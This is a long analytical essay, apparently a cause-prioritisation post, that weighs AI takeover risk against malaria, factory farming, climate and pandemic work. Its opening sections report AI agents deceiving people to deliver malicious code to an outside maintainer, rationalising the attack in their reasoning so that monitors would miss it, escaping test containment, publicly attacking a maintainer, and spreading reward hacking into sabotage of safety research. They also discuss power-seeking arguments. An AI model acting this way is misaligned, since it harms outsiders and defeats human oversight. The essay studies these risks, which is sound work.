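Every clearly invalid inference that the researchers found in the model's reasoning supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task. Motivated reasoning matters for safety because companies monitor AI systems partly by reading their reasoning. In a separate incident, Anthropic's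 monitor would probably have missed the problem because the reasoning seemed to excuse the behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the attack was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 made such an attempt in at most 1% of runs.

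Anthropic's improvement is hard to interpret, because its newer models also recognised much more often that someone was testing their alignment, and a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test has not become safer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the change. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to real people, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated.

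Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the nine runs, and Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the company called the model's behaviour severe. The company had already investigated four other cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as bad. A first scan for signs of internet access passed on only 9.2 million of those transcripts for closer review. A model with no internet access can't attack an outsider, so four in 481 million understates the rate among tests where an attack was possible. In all four cases, the instructions had also described a simulation with no internet connection, which makes the behaviour more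 excusable than in AISI's test.

These incidents, and the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at another company, also reflect careless testing. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that they involved different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He says nobody was monitoring any of the tests. Better monitoring would prevent many such incidents, but it wouldn't change what the models try to do.

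Some misbehaviour happens outside tests. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes an autonomous agent that, after a volunteer project rejected its code, published a personal attack on the maintainer to make him change his mind. Tests before release can also miss concerning behaviour. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release to date. Yet the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the model's most concerning behaviour emerged only after Anthropic had begun monitored internal use.

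This is good evidence that a model can know the rules and break them, so teaching a system to give the right answers does not guarantee the right conduct. That supports part of step 3. It is weaker evidence for step 4, because Mythos 5 deceived people to finish a task AISI had set, and nothing suggests it was trying to gain lasting power over anyone. An alert maintainer was also enough to stop it, though AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases.

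### Whether capable AI would seek power

The usual argument for step 4 is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. An AI system can't cure cancer or make money if someone switches it off, and more resources would usually help it do either. So whatever goal people train it to pursue, it may try to stay on and gather resources.

Thorstad objects that this argument conflates three claims. The first, that power would help an agent achieve its goals, is plausible. The second, that agents will therefore pursue power, is less certain because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires a third, stronger claim, that many kinds of agent will pursue power so far that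 humanity permanently loses control if they succeed. Thorstad calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds no good argument for it.

Misalignment is one route to human disempowerment, but not all misalignment is dangerous. An AI system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but threatens no one. To be dangerous, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Real examples are much milder. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

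Thorstad thinks only very simple systems would make such mistakes. He gave GPT-4o, by then an old model, Russell's goal and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It said it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that language models understand what people mean well enough to avoid these disasters, and expects serious mistakes to become rarer as systems grow more capable and are trained in more varied settings.

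AISI's results, which appeared after his June 2026 paper, weaken this part of his case. They show that what a model says when asked poorly predicts what it does in the middle of a long task. Mythos 5 could also explain why attacking the maintainer was wrong. Greater capability has not reliably made models safer either. When GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, which suggests that more capable models with the same inclinations would attack more often.

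In language models, too, learning one bad habit can lead to others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks. As soon as the model learned to cheat, it did worse on every test of misalignment and sabotaged safety research, which nobody had trained it to do. Because the researchers had encouraged the cheating, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

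Thorstad could rightly answer that sabotaging research and attacking one software project both fall far short of disempowering humanity. But his evidence that capable models have enough moral restraint to stop well before that point now looks weak.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which is based on counting possible goals. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the agent must stay on to get the best outcome. If staying on leaves nine outcomes open, the share rises to nine in ten. The theorem shows more generally that if one choice leaves open at least as many comparable futures as another, it is the best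 choice under at least as many assignments of values. Turner and colleagues conjecture from such results that agents will tend to gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad's first of three objections is that resistance to shutdown explains why a machine that wants to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to. Turner defines power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too.

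He then imagines adding Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents will go there and stay, so developers could remove the danger by building it. If that is implausible because a clever agent would see that those states are all much alike, then counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do, including how they respond to shutdown.

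The third objection, that training doesn't set values at random, is the most important. Someone might value helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more ways to make him a criminal. But this doesn't mean he nearly became one, because upbringing doesn't set values at random either.

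This seems to me to be a decisive objection to the counting argument, but it does not settle which way training pushes.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewards finishing the task above all, though they admit their evidence is indirect. If they are right, training may favour whatever helps to finish tasks, which on long and difficult tasks could include money, computing power and staying switched on. This is a better argument for step 4 than the theorem, and researchers can test it. The results so far are mixed. Models do break rules to finish tasks, but METR observed in May 2026 that there was no clear evidence of long-term power-seeking.

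A defender of Carlsmith could also say that Thorstad asks for too much, since a catastrophe could happen even if only a few kinds of agent sought total power, as long as enough of them succeeded. But those few would have to defeat people and all the other AI systems, so this reply makes step 4 easier to believe and step 5 harder. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, gives some support to step 5, arguing that AI systems could gather the resources to disempower people more easily if we had already given them crucial roles in the economy. Tests of today's models can't show whether we will do that or whether we could take the roles back, because both depend on future institutions.

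Thorstad has shown that the leading arguments leave a large gap between ordinary misalignment and catastrophe. He concludes only that these arguments fail to establish their claim, which does not show that catastrophe is improbable.

### Surveys and forecasts

No one can measure the last steps, so people have asked experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, roughly 15% of those contacted. For one question, respondents assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%, the same as in 2022.

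Answers to other questions in the 2023 survey show how unreliable such numbers are. The organisers asked one group for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes loss of control from another route to extinction, in which people misuse AI or have accidents with it, for example by creating new pathogens. Of the two estimates, only the 10% is specifically about misalignment.

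Forecasting panels have not reached agreement either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and about 0.4% among the superforecasters, and months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' record is a reason to listen to them, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years. They also underestimated how fast AI would progress after the tournament, by more than the experts did.

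The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of argument, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.1%. Both groups had read the same material and heard each other's best arguments, so ignorance of the other side's case can't explain much of the gap.

These figures all predate the AI agents of 2026. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. It also judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause it.

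Other forecasts are about timing. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, AI speeds up AI research so much that it surpasses people at nearly everything within a few years. If that happened, step 1 would come true decades before Carlsmith's deadline, leaving less time to fix misalignment, but this would not by itself make AI systems more likely to seek power.

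A wide spread of estimates doesn't show that the risk is negligible or that it is 50%. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on the method. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1.4%. Neither method is obviously wrong. A donor who would fund the same work at 0.4% as at 10% doesn't need to resolve the disagreement. A donor whose decision would change within that range should be wary of any single figure presented as the expert view.

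### Which steps are speculative

Swoboda and colleagues quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who calls the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Some steps in the argument for that claim are more speculative than others.

The incentives in step 2 are already visible, since leading companies are spending billions of dollars trying to build AI that can compete with people at almost all mental work. Step 1 is becoming less speculative, although the date remains a guess. Step 3 is partly supported by well-documented misalignment in current models, but nobody knows whether misalignment will be much harder to prevent in far more capable ones. Step 6 is mostly a value judgement. Almost everyone would call human extinction a catastrophe, but some weaker kinds of disempowerment might not be one.

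It is fair to call steps 4 and 5 speculative. Researchers have seen AI systems deceive and break rules in pursuit of assigned tasks, but they haven't seen one try to gain lasting power, let alone succeed. Mitchell's "very unlikely" is also a speculative forecast about those two steps, because it rests on her doubt that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values.

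## Whether other problems matter whatever happens with AI

Premise 2 of the original argument is that malaria, factory farming, climate change and similar problems will matter however AI turns out. That doesn't settle whether the work a donor funds today will keep its value. A vaccine designed with AI might make the malaria research she paid for worthless by 2035, even though malaria is still killing people. Or AI might help to eradicate malaria by then, and a child saved in 2027 by a bed net she funded would still be alive.

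We can test premise 2 against three futures. In the first, transformative AI does not arrive for many decades, if at all. In the second, it arrives soon, does roughly what people want and makes the world much richer. In the third, it is catastrophically misaligned. Premise 2 is easy to accept in the first future because the other problems continue much as before, so the dispute is about the second and third.

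The dispute also involves two different claims: that AI makes other work pointless, and that other work keeps its value but AI work does more good. Premise 2 responds to the first claim as it applies to malaria, but AI work might still do more good than work on malaria.

### Three arguments that AI undercuts other work

Someone who wants to stop work on other problems to focus on AI can argue that well-behaved AI will solve those problems, that misaligned AI will kill us and so make them irrelevant, or that AI will change the world so much that present plans will be obsolete.

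The hope that AI will solve everything is probably the most popular of these arguments, but children would still die of malaria while the world waited. The argument applies less well to alignment, because people need to solve alignment before they trust such an AI with anything important, whereas a cure for malaria would be just as welcome afterwards. Without that difference, the argument would seem to imply that nobody needs to work on alignment either, since a sufficiently capable AI could presumably solve that too.

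A bigger difficulty is that most problems take more than an invention to solve. Drugs have made HIV a manageable illness, but patients still lost their treatment when the United States cut its aid programmes in 2025. AI will probably also help less with problems where opponents of a solution can use it too. Meat companies will use it to make factory farms more profitable, whereas nobody is likely to use it to hinder work against malaria, because no industry profits from the disease.

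Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, takes up the point about delivery in a 2026 request for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. It describes a future in which AI compresses many decades of medical progress into a few years. The obstacle would then be getting treatments approved and delivered, especially to the poor. Clinical trial networks and competent regulators take years to build, so work on them now would be more valuable if transformative AI were coming. Coefficient Giving also describes a worse possibility, in which AI takes over the call-centre and software work that poor countries sell abroad and reduces the tax revenue that funds their health systems. AI could go well for the world as a whole and still leave many people who need bed nets worse off.

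If AI kills everyone in 2032, no charity's long-term plans will matter. But a worldwide nuclear war would also ruin most of those plans, and hardly anyone thinks we should therefore work only on preventing one. The case for treating AI differently has to depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Toby Ord once put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten for AI and one in a thousand for nuclear war. One in ten is alarming, but it leaves a nine in ten chance that work on malaria keeps its value. Even at 20%, the median estimate of the worried forecasters in the previous section, the risk would reduce the expected value of other work by at most a fifth. Catastrophe would have to be both almost certain and soon to make that work nearly worthless.

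Another argument is that donors should save their money until the effects of AI are clearer, because AI will make present plans obsolete. Nuclear weapons prompted similar expectations. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, barring something unforeseeable, by the end of the century humanity would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or united under a single government. Nuclear weapons did change a great deal, but diplomacy and conventional armies still mattered. Waiting also does harm, because charities that stop work lose the staff and expertise they would need later. And some of what we learn now, such as what makes chickens suffer, will probably still be true.

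One failed prophecy is weak evidence about AI, however, and there are good reasons to take obsolescence seriously. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) expect little about the world to be the same by about 2035. They would count a project's effects after such a change as worth roughly nothing, unless there is a specific reason to think those effects would last. Their example is a promise by McDonald's to buy only cage-free eggs. One estimate of what such promises achieve in Poland assumed that they would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. When Vaintrob and West applied a simple AI penalty of about 10% a year, the median fell to nine years. They stress that they spent only two or three days on the review.

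Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animals at Coefficient Giving, replied with six possibilities for 2050. The promise would be irrelevant if there were no physical humans, if food had changed beyond recognition, or if people no longer wanted McDonald's. It could still matter if McDonald's outlasted a radical transformation, if AGI were about as disruptive as the internet, or if AGI never came. He saw no reason to think the last three were unlikely enough to ignore.

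West answered that a McDonald's without human workers would already belong to a very strange world. Companies now use a 40% rise in egg prices as an excuse to abandon their promises, and they would have a stronger excuse if the entire economic order were overthrown. By then, someone might also have found a more profitable way to farm than battery cages, perhaps an even crueller one. This is a strong reason to discount the value of the promise, but not to zero. If there is a one in four chance that the promise survives, the right discount is three quarters.

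### When other work is outweighed without being undercut

Someone who prioritizes AI can accept all of these replies and still think that an hour spent on AI does far more good. Forum users who raised this objection thought the debate about undercutting was irrelevant.

An invented example shows when undercutting matters. Suppose a $3,000 gift to malaria work would save one life if AI changed nothing, but AI lowers the expected benefit by 30%, to 0.7 lives. If the same gift to alignment research would save two lives in expectation, research ranks first with or without the reduction. If it would save half a life, malaria work ranks first either way. The reduction changes the ranking only if research would save between 0.7 lives and one. Some people suspect that AI removes roughly 50% to 90% of the value of other work, which could change many more rankings without making that work useless.

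But AI also makes some projects more valuable, so no single percentage applies to all of them. Rules that make it harder to buy the ingredients for a biological weapon may achieve little today, since few people know how to use those ingredients. If AI gives that knowledge to anyone who asks, getting the ingredients could become the main obstacle.

Misalignment also doesn't necessarily deserve more priority than malaria, even if AI as a whole does. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) argues for a "third way" between concentrating on AI safety and going back to causes such as global health. He wants effective altruists to take on other neglected questions about the arrival of AGI, such as how AI might be used to persuade people and whether AI systems could have interests that matter. A donor who agrees with him that AI comes first might still not give her next dollar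 to alignment research.

### When the benefits arrive

How much AI undercuts a project depends heavily on when its benefits arrive. An insecticide-treated net lasts about three years, whereas better schooling raises a child's earnings over a whole career, and medical research can take decades to produce a treatment.

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that AI ends a benefit, either by killing the people who receive it or by giving them something better. The chance that the benefit is still there is 90% after one year, 81% after two and 73% after three. A benefit spread evenly over three years therefore keeps about 81% of its value, the average of those figures. One spread evenly over 30 years keeps about 29%. To match the three-year project, the 30-year one would have to do nearly three times as much good in total before adjusting for AI.

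In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, Tristan Cook argues that people who fund global health and animal welfare should shift some money from slow projects, such as education or better animal welfare laws, to fast ones, such as providing pain relief, and shift more as AGI looks closer. If they knew that AGI was a year away and that slow projects would achieve nothing after it, they should spend everything on fast ones. They don't know this, so he recommends only a partial shift. Cook modelled this trade-off but warns that the results are sensitive to the assumptions, so the model is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size.

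The effect on a real charity can be large. GiveWell marks down future benefits by a fixed percentage for each year people wait for them. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI stands for transformative AI) calculates that raising this rate from 4% to 7% would cut GiveWell's estimates of the value of charities that treat children for parasitic worms by 45% to 46%. Raising it to 5% would cut them by 19%. These charities are unusually sensitive to the rate because most of the benefit GiveWell attributes to them is higher earnings in adult life.

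One commenter objected that the same discount should not apply to saving lives, and I think that's right. A net protects a child for about three years, but if it saves her, she may live for another sixty. If AI eradicates malaria in year five, the net has still saved her, and AI might make the rest of her life longer and better. The 10% in the example above includes the chance that AI replaces a benefit with something better, so it is much too high for a child's life, which only a catastrophe would take away. The commenter added that it could be years before transformative AI made much difference in the poorest countries, which is a reason to discount income gains there at a lower rate too.

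Believing that AI will solve malaria can be a reason to spend more on malaria now. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so rich that global health needs less charity. This is its secondary reason for the increase; the main one is that it expects other donors to give more soon. A donor who has a fixed sum for health and expects the need for it to fall should spend it sooner. This doesn't determine how large that sum should be.

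Besides spending quickly, funders can allow for AI by changing what they fund. *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (Conrad, 2026) argues that funders outside AI should favour work that would hold up if transformative AI came soon. Conrad funds alternatives to conventional meat, including cultivated meat, which companies grow from animal cells. He puts the chance of AGI or transformative AI within one to six years at 50% or more. He reasons that if AI speeds up the science of cultivated meat, the obstacle will be permission to sell it, so lobbying regulators becomes a better use of money.

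He compares his colleagues to the health and climate funders who did not prepare for a Trump victory in 2024, though it was about as likely as not, and then watched the new administration dismantle the US aid agency and much of the country's climate legislation. The comparison is good because those funders needed a plan for a Trump victory even if they couldn't predict one.

Conrad's post is about how to stop AI from undercutting a grantmaker's work, but a commenter asked whether AI already matters more than that work. The commenter found it strange that anyone could come to expect AI so soon and not reconsider which field to work in. Conrad agreed and said he had been thinking about it for months. He still doubted that many health and animal grantmakers would switch, mainly because they know their own fields and would be less useful in a new one, but he admitted that staying might be a form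 of denial.

### Whether factory farming would survive

People disagree more about what would happen to factory farming if AI goes well than about what would happen to malaria. Contributors to the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (March 2026) debated whether AGI will go well for animals if it goes well for humans.

Vaintrob and West think that farm animals will probably lose their economic use, as oxen did when tractors arrived. They expect most animal suffering in a transformed world to be among wild animals, which people would preserve because they are attached to nature. They therefore advise animal charities not to assume, when planning for the distant future, that factory farms will still exist.

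*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* takes the opposite view, estimating a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete if transformative AI arrives. It gives cultivated meat an 80% chance of becoming technically possible for the full range of animal products in that case. If that happens, it estimates a 40% chance that cultivated meat, or some other method without living animals, will supply most meat. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, to whom the piece replies, agrees about the technology but thinks people are more likely to want to eat the alternatives, and puts the chance of adoption at 70%, which would make the total 56%.

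The lower figure rests on the argument that robots and better biology would make both cultivated and conventional meat cheap. A millionaire who could eat either kind for about $10 a year would ignore a 25-cent difference and choose the one she preferred. Only 13% of consumers now say they would prefer cultivated meat. The author does see some hope in wealth, because people who can afford anything might pay for farms that treat animals well.

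He calls the 40% a guess, and his whole estimate assumes that humans as we know them continue to exist. Some commenters who work on AI safety don't expect that even if things go well. They imagine a future of mostly digital people, who wouldn't need meat, with a few biological humans living somewhat as the Amish do now. Much of this disagreement about farming is therefore about how strange the future will be, which surveys of today's shoppers can't settle.

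The evidence about the next few years favours the pessimists. In *AI and Cultivated Meat*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Moulange and McAuliffe (2026) examined how AI could help bring cultivated meat to market within five years. They found that it could help a lot with the science, such as working out what to feed the cells, although companies keep their data secret and few have the money or staff to take advantage. They found no obvious way for it to change the minds of politicians who ban cultivated meat or consumers who dislike the idea. Conventional meat producers can use AI too, and have more data and capital. They conclude that, whatever funders think about AI, those who believe in cultivated meat should try to prevent further bans and find out whether people buy it in place of ordinary meat.

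But that report assumes that transformative AI doesn't arrive within the five years. Bollard has made a similar argument about AGI itself. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in August 2025 whether he was just making conditions more tolerable until AI solved the problem. Bollard answered that better technology might bring even more intensive farming, and that cultural and political barriers would remain even if AGI invented excellent substitutes for meat. His answer is believable if AI mainly speeds up research, but harder to believe if AI can do every human job, including those of lobbyists and regulators, because we have no good reason to expect food politics to stay the same when everything around it changes.

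The historical evidence doesn't clearly support either side. A commenter on *Incumbents Might Be Replaced During AI Takeoff, Including in Animal Agriculture* points out that factory farming replaced small family farms very quickly, so farming could change that fast again. The post's author agreed, but replied that the industry has been hard to disrupt since it industrialised. Vaintrob and West also worry that governments could keep farms going after demand disappears. The US government already buys surplus farm produce, and some American dockworkers are still paid under union contracts although machines now do their work.

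Some people would fund long-term animal work even if factory farms had only a small chance of lasting, because those farms might be so numerous, perhaps on other planets. Vaintrob and West reject this for much the same reason one might refuse to pay Pascal's mugger. Unless someone can explain how today's work would improve that distant future, it might just as easily make things worse. For instance, an AI taught to care about the welfare of farm animals might keep farms running humanely when they would otherwise have closed.

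Some work makes sense on either view. *TAI-driven clean meat won’t solve the problem but changes movement strategy anyway* gives the example of getting religious approval for cultivated meat, which might otherwise be off limits to some two billion Muslims. In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a leading authority on Islamic law, conditionally approved cultivated meat. If AI solved the technical problems in 2030, that ruling would already be in place.

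### How far "regardless of AI outcomes" holds for each problem

The table shows what would happen to the value of present work on each problem.

| Problem | No transformative AI | Transformative AI goes well | Catastrophic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Survives | Survives for lives already saved; shrinks for research into new drugs; grows for clinics and regulators that could deliver them | Shrinks to the years of life before the catastrophe |
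| Factory farming | Survives | Survives for suffering already prevented; otherwise shrinks if farms disappear and may grow if they would have expanded | Shrinks to the suffering prevented beforehand |
| Climate change | Survives | Shrinks for emissions cuts if AI makes clean energy and carbon removal cheap; survives for protection against disasters in the next few years | Shrinks, because most of the benefit would have come later |
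| Engineered pandemics | Survives | Grows while AI makes pathogens easier to design; may shrink once AI provides better defences | Mostly shrinks, but grows if the defences stop an AI from using a pathogen against people |

Premise 2 is strongest for malaria work that saves lives soon. If AI goes well, the children saved by nets and vaccines will live to benefit from it. If there is a catastrophe, a child saved by a net in 2027 might have only a few more years, far fewer than her parents hoped for but still worth having. The premise is weaker for slow projects such as basic research, which AI might overtake.

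Factory farming reforms matter whatever happens with AI if they help animals within a few years. A commenter on *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* estimated that a campaign to get shrimp electrically stunned before slaughter would keep about half its value even if the world were certain to end in ten years. A law that takes fifteen years to pass and another ten to enforce is much riskier to pursue, because its value depends on whether farms outlast the arrival of AI, which nobody knows.

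The premise that some problems matter whatever happens with AI is most misleading for climate change. Warming will matter in any future with people in it, but most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes decades later, when AI might have provided cheap ways to remove carbon or there might be nobody left to protect. Another commenter on the same post concluded that adapting to climate change becomes more important relative to cutting emissions, and would focus on disasters that could happen within about twenty years, such as extreme weather on several continents at once. That is reasonable for someone who expects transformative AI soon, but if it never comes, the emissions we failed to cut will keep warming the planet for centuries.

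How much engineered pandemics matter depends on what happens with AI, because AI is a large part of what makes the problem urgent. The same commenter thought AI probably makes such pandemics more likely, and would favour early warning systems and rapid-response plans over measures that take a long time to become widespread, such as fitting buildings with germ-killing ultraviolet lamps. Unlike the other three problems, this one could also be a way for misalignment to cause a catastrophe, since a misaligned AI might use a pathogen to kill people. Funding pandemic defences could therefore also reduce the danger from AI.

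## How importance, tractability and neglectedness combine

Spending another $3,000 on a problem can be a poor use of money even if the problem matters in every possible future. People who put misalignment first rank problems by marginal value, which they usually estimate by multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving created this framework, and 80,000 Hours then turned it into a formula with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed research group at Oxford.

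### The formula

Each factor is a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When we multiply the three ratios, "share of the problem solved" cancels because it is on the bottom of the first and the top of the second. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way between the second and the third. This leaves good done ÷ extra dollars, or marginal value.

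A donor who already knows roughly how many lives a dollar saves, as with bed nets, doesn't need to consider importance, tractability and neglectedness separately. 80,000 Hours built the framework for work such as political advocacy and original research, where nobody has such a figure. In those cases, it may be easier to guess how bad a problem is, what doubling the effort would achieve and how much effort already goes into it than to guess the value of one more dollar directly.

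The formula also follows from a curve of progress against resources. Let V be the good of solving the whole problem, R the resources people have devoted to it, and p(R) the share of it that those resources solve. One extra dollar solves a further p′(R), the slope of the curve at R, so marginal value is V × p′(R). Multiplying and dividing by R gives:

marginal value = V × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R)

V is importance. The term in square brackets is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. The last term is neglectedness, since a dollar is a larger proportion of a small budget than of a big one. What R includes depends on the problem. Bed nets wear out, so R for bed nets is the spending over a few years. Someone needs to invent a malaria vaccine only once, so R for the vaccine is everything people have ever spent trying to invent it.

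All this is algebra that holds for any smooth curve, so it doesn't show that neglected problems are better to fund. If tractability rises as fast as neglectedness falls, an extra dollar does as much good in a well-funded field as in a neglected one.

### Logarithmic returns

Neglectedness becomes a useful guide if tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows, so that every doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. If going from $10 million to $20 million solves 7% of a problem, so does going from $1 billion to $2 billion, at a hundred times the cost. Returns are then logarithmic, and the share solved with resources R is p(R) = k × ln R plus a constant. The marginal value of resources is V × k/R, where V is the value of solving the whole problem. If V and k are the same, a field with ten times the budget therefore offers a tenth of the marginal value.

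Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave one reason to expect logarithmic returns when nobody knows how hard a problem is. Suppose a problem is solved all at once when spending reaches some threshold, as a mathematical conjecture might be. The threshold is somewhere between $1 million and $1 trillion, and each of the six factors of ten in that range seems equally likely to contain it. Each tenfold increase in spending then has a one in six chance of reaching the threshold, and each doubling has about a 5% chance. Returns are logarithmic here only because we don't know where the threshold is, so someone who knows more about the problem should use a different curve.

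His other reason applies to fields that contain many separate problems, where people tend to solve the cheap ones first. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. He grants that drug approvals may have slowed for other reasons too. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* has an example closer to malaria. In the 2000s, wider vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money, but funders have since taken those opportunities, and the cheapest programmes now cost about $3,000 per life. These examples are good evidence that returns diminish, but much weaker evidence that they diminish at exactly the logarithmic rate.

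The rate at which returns diminish matters most for young fields, where Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic rule to be least accurate. He cites a study that counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in new ones. On a square-root curve, a hundredfold increase in resources cuts marginal value by a factor of 10, compared with 100 on a logarithmic curve. If alignment research is still young enough to follow the square-root curve, its growth has reduced the value of the next dollar by less than the logarithmic rule implies.

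### Two invented problems

Suppose problem A is certain, like malaria, while problem B is a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening. B would kill far more people if it happened and gets a tenth as much funding, but it is much harder to make progress on. The last column shows B with the chance cut to 1%.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem B at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is real | 100% | 10% | 1% |
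| Deaths if it is real | 1 million | 50 million | 50 million |
| Importance (expected deaths) | 1 million | 5 million | 500,000 |
| Tractability (share solved by 1% more spending) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Present spending | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Neglectedness (increase from an extra $1 million) | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected lives saved by an extra $1 million | 100 | 500 | 50 |

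If the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, the next $1 million does five times as much good if spent on B as on A, even though A is certain and ten times as tractable. If the chance is 1%, the money does twice as much good if spent on A. The same is true if the chance stays at 10% but present spending on B rises to $1 billion. So a defender of A can argue for it by showing that the disaster is less likely than people think, or that work on B already has plenty of money.

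At 2%, the two problems are equally important, and the next $1 million saves 100 lives in either. Preferring A because it is certain would then discount B twice, as premise 4 does.

### Where certainty enters

A problem's importance is proportional to the chance that it is real, and its tractability to the chance that work on it succeeds. Cotton-Barratt illustrates the second point with an estimate for nuclear fusion. He supposes that fusion power would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time we have spent 100 times as much as we have so far. For research like this, he estimates the value of an extra dollar as the annual benefit times the chance of success, divided by annual spending and by the natural logarithm of 100 (about 4.6). That comes to about $22, or about $11 if the chance of success were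 25%.

Neglectedness measures how much others are spending on a problem, and doesn't directly measure how likely the problem is. "Malaria is certain, but misalignment is neglected" therefore doesn't compare the two problems, because it gives the certainty of one and the neglectedness of the other. A problem can also be both certain and neglected. Parasitic worms and other neglected tropical diseases affect more than a billion people, and 80,000 Hours notes that they are far easier to treat than cancer.

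Uncertainty does cause errors when the factors depend on each other. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (Fin Moorhouse, 2024) imagines a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One is practically impossible and pays $1,000, and the other is trivial and pays $1. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of solving the puzzle is about 50%, so multiplying the averages values an attempt at about $250. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the big prize comes only with the impossible puzzle.

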